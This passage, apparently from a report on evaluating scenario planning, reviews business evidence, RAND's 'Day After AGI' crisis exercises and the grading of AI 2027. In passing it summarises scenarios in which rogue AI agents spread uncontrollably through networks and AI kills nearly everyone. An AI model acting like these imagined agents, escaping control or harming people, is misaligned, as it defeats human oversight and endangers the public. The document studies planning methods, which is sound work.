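| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This result is probably the most relevant one for AI policy, because the labour ministry's plan to build capacity and watch signposts is also a flexible option. But the evidence for it has three weaknesses. The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. Participants read in the questionnaire which options were more flexible, and this may have hinted at the expected answer. The statistical test treated 351 answers as independent, though they came from only 27 people.

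The flexible choice is also not always better. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that many experts kept the least flexible option because American infrastructure was in such poor condition that it needed work in any scenario. If the labour ministry's flexible plan would take 6 years to prepare and AGI arrived in 5, a workshop that drew officials away from the crash programme would have made things worse.

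### Company performance and the Shell story

A more direct test is to compare companies that use scenarios with companies that don't. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis did this in 2001 and found that the companies using scenarios grew faster, made higher profits and earned more on their capital. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the causation may run the other way, because a successful company can more easily afford a planning department.

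Shell's success in 1973 made the method famous, but it is even weaker evidence. Many things besides planning affect how a company fares in an oil crisis, and nobody can observe how Shell would have done without its scenarios. Much of the credit may belong to the team's analysis of the oil-producing countries, which a rival could have done without writing any scenarios. The best-known account is Wack's own, and even he reported that only a minority of the company's decision centres used the scenarios at first.

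Success stories also reach the public more easily than failures. Suppose scenario planning had no effect, and one company in 20 was, by luck, unusually well prepared for a crisis in 1981. About 380 companies in the Fortune 1000 used scenarios, so about 19 of them would have had an impressive story to tell. The rest would have had little reason to publish their experience.

Reviewers of the wider literature have reached similar conclusions. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most authors claim that scenario planning works but rarely explain how its recommended steps produce particular results. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, judged the research highly relevant but not very rigorous. Abdelwahed and colleagues, who want to automate the method, say the evidence that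 it counters bias is mixed.

The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy when they contain irrelevant information, when the people who would have to act do not support them, or when nobody builds them into the organisation's routines. Checking the scenarios more carefully for consistency would not prevent these organisational failures.

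Frith and Tapinos limit their theory to managers who take part in workshops, excluding those who only read the results. Most people encounter AI scenarios by reading them. Any benefit of a workshop may be weaker for these readers, because they have not had to defend their assumptions to anyone.

### Crisis exercises about AGI

The AI field's closest equivalent to those workshops is a series of "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. In a two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players need no preparation.

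In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players first learn of a massive cyberattack from an unidentified source. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computer networks, with no known motive. The players must recommend a response at each stage.

RAND ran this scenario four times with different players. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they thought the government most needed a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system at short notice, backup systems for essential services and a plan written in advance. Many doubted that the government could do much once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

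Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report six runs of a scenario in which players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

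The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. The two-hour exercise therefore revealed some of the same disagreements that divide forecasters, but a game cannot show which player is right about the advantage of being first.

RAND has used the format widely. Rich Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 hours of play. The centre's web page, *“Day After” AGI Games*, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in a scenario about biological threats asked for better disease surveillance and closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread.

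RAND designed the exercises to find out what information, capabilities and plans a government would want in a crisis. The resulting lists are useful for that purpose but less useful for setting a budget, because players who have just imagined a rogue AI attacking the electricity grid will naturally ask for a more resilient grid, and nobody makes them weigh that spending against spending on hospitals or a different AI risk.

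Intelligence Rising is an older game in which teams play governments and AI companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It concludes that races make the situation unstable and that cooperation between countries is crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them, and the security of the companies' computer systems mattered a great deal.

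These observations describe how people behave under rules that the game's designers wrote. If the rules make racing dangerous, players will find that racing is dangerous. Money is probably a smaller source of bias, because facilitators received a fixed rate and about half of the games were unpaid. The more serious weakness is that people who ran the game also judged what the players had learned.

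Neither team appears to have published a study of whether participants later made different decisions at work. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, researchers could have studied whether officials who had played Robot Insurgency responded differently from colleagues who had not.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a rare example of a scenario whose writers have compared it with events. In grading its predictions for 2025, they estimated that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, so a year of real progress took AI about as far as the story had expected in eight months. Their preliminary figure for July 2026 was 75 per cent.

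If the pace stayed constant, these figures could be used to stretch the story's calendar from its publication in April 2025:

| Event in the story | Original date | At 65% of the pace | At 75% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programs better than any human | March 2027 | March 2028 | Autumn 2027 |
| AI does AI research better than any human | September 2027 | End of 2028 | Mid-2028 |

This calculation assumes the later part of the story is as accurate as the first. The first part mostly extends existing trends, and even Narayanan and Kapoor's camp did not strongly disagree with the *AI 2027* group about the near future. The story's most disputed claim is that automated research will make progress dozens of times faster, and the grades for 2025 do not test that. The *AI 2027* group also graded its own work and had to decide how to combine different measures into one percentage.

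Grading makes more sense for *AI 2027* than for most scenarios, because its dates were close to what Kokotajlo expected when he began writing, and many people understandably read it as a forecast. The grades help protect those readers from being misled by a vivid story that turns out to be wrong. They also help planners who never believed the dates. For example, an official who needs 18 months to prepare for AI that outperforms every programmer can use the grades as a signpost for when to start.

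Even if *AI 2027* predicted 2025 accurately, that is no reason to expect the theft of Agent-2 or the whistleblower, which it does not present as separate forecasts. A scenario can also be useful when its predictions are wrong. Shell's planners got the date of the oil shock wrong by two years, and the company still gained from having thought about it. Judging *AI 2027* as a scenario would require finding out whether people who used it made better plans, and checking its dates against events cannot show that.

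### Scenarios that change what they describe

Unlike predictions about volcanoes, forecasts and scenarios about AI can affect what they describe, because the people who shape AI's course read them. Sarma and colleagues call this *reflexivity*. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talented researchers, which may speed progress up. Forecasts of slow progress may discourage investment or make governments complacent.

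Moore's law is their main example. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The observation gradually became a target. In 1994 the American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for a shared plan, which let chip makers, investors and governments agree on what each would need and when. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up with the predicted rate.

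Sarma and colleagues think shared timelines for AI could give people a common target and help them coordinate safety research and regulation. But shared timelines could also produce a race. If a company's directors read that competitors will have AGI in 2028, they may spend more and test less to have it in 2027. A forecast can affect spending and precautions in this way even though it cannot make AGI possible by a given date.

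Critics fear that race scenarios encourage racing. An official who finds the race in *AI 2027* convincing may conclude that the United States must go faster and guard its secrets more closely. Chinese officials who read the same scenario would have a reason to go faster too. Each government would then see the other's response as confirmation that they are in a race.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that a warning can prevent what it depicts. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, AI kills nearly everyone, which does not make racing look attractive. Some climate scientists also defend high-emissions scenarios as warnings that can help prevent the outcomes they describe.

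Both effects are possible, and RAND's exercise about China's programme gives a little evidence for each. All the players received the same news about a race, but some wanted to accelerate and others wanted an agreement, depending on their beliefs about the advantage of being first and the danger to humanity. This suggests that a race scenario will strengthen the case for speed among people who think a race can be won. *AI 2027* sends a mixed message about racing. In its less disastrous ending, the United States pauses to rebuild and still finishes first, so a reader could conclude that racing is safe if one slows down at the right moment.

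Authors can reduce this risk by publishing more than one scenario. A set that includes a race both sides lose, a race one side wins and an agreement that holds will make it harder to treat a race as inevitable. Authors can also explain which decisions would shift the world from one scenario to another. Kokotajlo and colleagues did some of this by writing two endings, but both endings branch from the same race in October 2027.

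A scenario that succeeds as a warning makes its own forecast less accurate. If *AI 2027* had led governments to slow AI development in 2025, its grade would have fallen even though it had done what its authors hoped. But there is little sign that it slowed anyone down that year, so the simpler explanation for the 65 per cent is that its authors overestimated the pace of progress.

### Cited scenarios and changed decisions

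To show that a scenario changed a decision, someone would have to identify the decision, show what the organisation had intended to do before, and rule out other reasons for the change. Scenario authors sometimes measure their influence by who has read or discussed their work, but an official may mention a scenario in a speech to support a decision already made, or attend a workshop without changing any plans.

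Some business cases come closer to this standard. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that a scenario called "Brave New World" convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The scenario described a deregulated global market quite unlike the one in which UPS operated in 2001. But nobody knows whether UPS would have made the investment anyway, and the article treats the case as an anecdote.

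Governments have used AI scenarios. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the full-day exercise on which Cass-Beggs and da Mota based their report. They urge governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, but describe their findings as preliminary and hope they will lead to more detailed planning. The International Monetary Fund's workshop produced conclusions for finance ministries to consider. The published accounts do not link either exercise to a new law, budget or institution.

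AI companies changed some decisions in 2026, but they attributed the changes to test results, the Hugging Face break-in and the need for better security and safety, not to scenarios. Scenarios may have had an earlier and less visible influence, because every if-then commitment starts with someone imagining a dangerous model. But that influence would be hard to separate from the influence of the companies' own tests.

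The lack of documented changes is only weak evidence that scenarios have no effect. Governments rarely publish the reasons for their security decisions, and an exercise may prepare officials for a crisis that has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues observe a similar problem with forecasts, which decision-makers have historically used too little, partly because they cannot learn from a probability how their own choices would affect it. Scenario planners also have no measure comparable to the accuracy scores available to forecasters.

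Organizers could create a comparison group by choosing at random who plays first. Girven reports 1,400 hours of play, equivalent to about 700 places in a two-hour exercise. RAND could have invited 700 officials and randomly chosen half to play first while the other half waited. Both groups could have divided the same imaginary budget before and after the first half played, then reported six months later on what they had done at work. Among the transport planners, support for the least flexible option fell by 15 percentage points. A shift that large would probably have been detectable, even though players in the same room influence each other. Independent experts could also have rated both groups' plans without knowing who had played.
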